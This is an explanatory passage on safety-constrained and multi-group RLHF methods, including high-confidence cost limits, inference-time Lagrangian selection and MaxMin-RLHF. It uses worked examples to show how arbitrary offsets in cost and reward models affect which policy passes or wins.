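A policy can also seem to meet a limit by chance, because the developer estimates its average cost from a sample. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) deal with this in two steps. During training, they add a margin to the average cost, proportional to the standard deviation of the costs, and require the total to stay within the limit. They then test the trained model on prompts set aside for this. If the upper end of a confidence interval for its average cost is above the limit, the method returns no model.

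Suppose 100 test answers have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is 0.5, and the upper bound at 90% confidence is about −0.35, so the model meets a limit of 0. With an average of −0.5, the bound would be about 0.15, and the model would fail.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the new method never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. In single runs with stricter limits, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five.

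The guarantee covers only sampling error, though. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so the data don't determine its zero point, and adding 10 to every cost could make the same models fail. "Safe" here therefore means that a model's average cost is below a partly arbitrary number. Using GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers avoids this problem. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers for harmlessness 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29% of the time.

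Since the limit applies to an average, a developer could fix it with a single reference. For example, people could approve an answer to each test prompt, and the developer could score those answers with the same cost model and use their average cost as the limit. The offsets would cancel, and passing would mean the policy is no more harmful on average than the approved answers. A policy could still pass with some unsafe answers if its safe answers brought the average down.

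### A limit applied while sampling

Developers can also impose a cost limit without training the policy. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small set of calibration prompts to choose the multiplier λ, then pick the answer with the highest r − λ·c. They prove that the average cost of the optimal KL-regularised policy never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit.

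Their cost model also learned only from comparisons. They set the limit at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Llama model's average cost was already low. These limits make sense relative to each model's starting level, but readers can't tell from either number how harmful an answer is allowed to be.

The result depends heavily on where the limit is set. The table shows how different limits affect the best of 20 answers from Llama 3.2 3B.

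| Limit on average cost | Multiplier λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Impossible |

Suppose the developer keeps the limit at −4 but retrains the cost model, and every cost comes out 0.5 higher. The limit is now as strict as −4.5 was before, and λ rises from 0.61 to 17.37, so helpfulness hardly affects selection any more. If the costs are instead 1 higher than before, no λ can meet the limit, while if they are 1 lower, λ is 0 and safety has no effect on selection.

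When separate reward and cost models judged the answers, best-of-N sampling with the calibrated λ gave the best tradeoff of any method that left the policy untrained, although Safe RLHF, which trains the policy, did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged them, changing λ made little difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That makes it a poor choice for measuring a tradeoff, since it may have been rating overall quality both times.

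### Helping the group with the lowest reward

The objectives can also be the preferences of different people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort raters into groups with similar preferences, train a reward model for each group, and try to raise the lowest group's average reward:

```
maximise over policies:   min over groups g of [ average of r_g(x,y) ]  −  β · KL
```

One algorithm for combining the preferences of several groups finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. But each group's reward model has its own offsets, and comparisons within a group can't show whether its members are better or worse off than another group's.

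Suppose one group wants detailed answers and another wants brief ones, and a developer must choose among three policies. The starting model gets an average reward of 1 from the detail group and 0 from the brevity group.

| Policy | Detail group | Brevity group | Lower of the two | Lower, after adding 10 to the brevity group | Lower, after subtracting 10 from it | Smaller gain over the starting model |
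|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium answers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −8 | 2 |
| Short answers | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −7 | 0.5 |
| Best policy | | | Medium | Long | Short | Medium |

Adding 10 to the brevity group's rewards makes the detail group look worst off whatever the policy does, which makes long answers win. Subtracting 10 instead makes short answers win.

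The last column removes the offsets by subtracting each group's average reward for the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The rule then picks the policy with the largest gain for the group that gains least. *MaxMin-RLHF*'s published algorithm compares the average rewards without subtracting this baseline.

Its results were nevertheless encouraging. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but not short, while *MaxMin-RLHF* satisfied both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on three datasets, each with two groups of raters that GPT-4 simulated. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when judging by the second group's preferences.

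| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. The advantage over a single reward with equal groups could be chance, but the gap of 10 to 15 points in the last row appears in all three datasets. The two groups' average rewards may have happened to be close, so that the missing baseline did little harm.

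Reward models for small groups are also prone to error because they learn from little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reduces these errors by learning what the groups' preferences have in common. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the minimum as a limiting case of a wider family of rules. Each rule defines a target set of average rewards, and training brings the policy's average rewards as close to that set as possible. These rules also need a zero, because adding an offset to the rewards moves them relative to the target.

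Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the units. If the brevity group's members disagreed so much that its rewards shrank to a fifth of their size, its gains would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and short answers would win. Dividing each group's rewards by their spread would correct this, but it would also give a group with trivial preferences as much influence as a group with strong preferences.

Choosing a baseline is also a judgement about fairness. If the starting model already writes the long answers that the detail group likes, measuring gains from that point treats the group's advantage as deserved. A developer who wants to correct the imbalance could instead ask each group which answers it finds acceptable and set the group's zero at that level. A demanding group would then look worse off than an easily satisfied one, and training would shift the policy more toward the demanding group's preferences.
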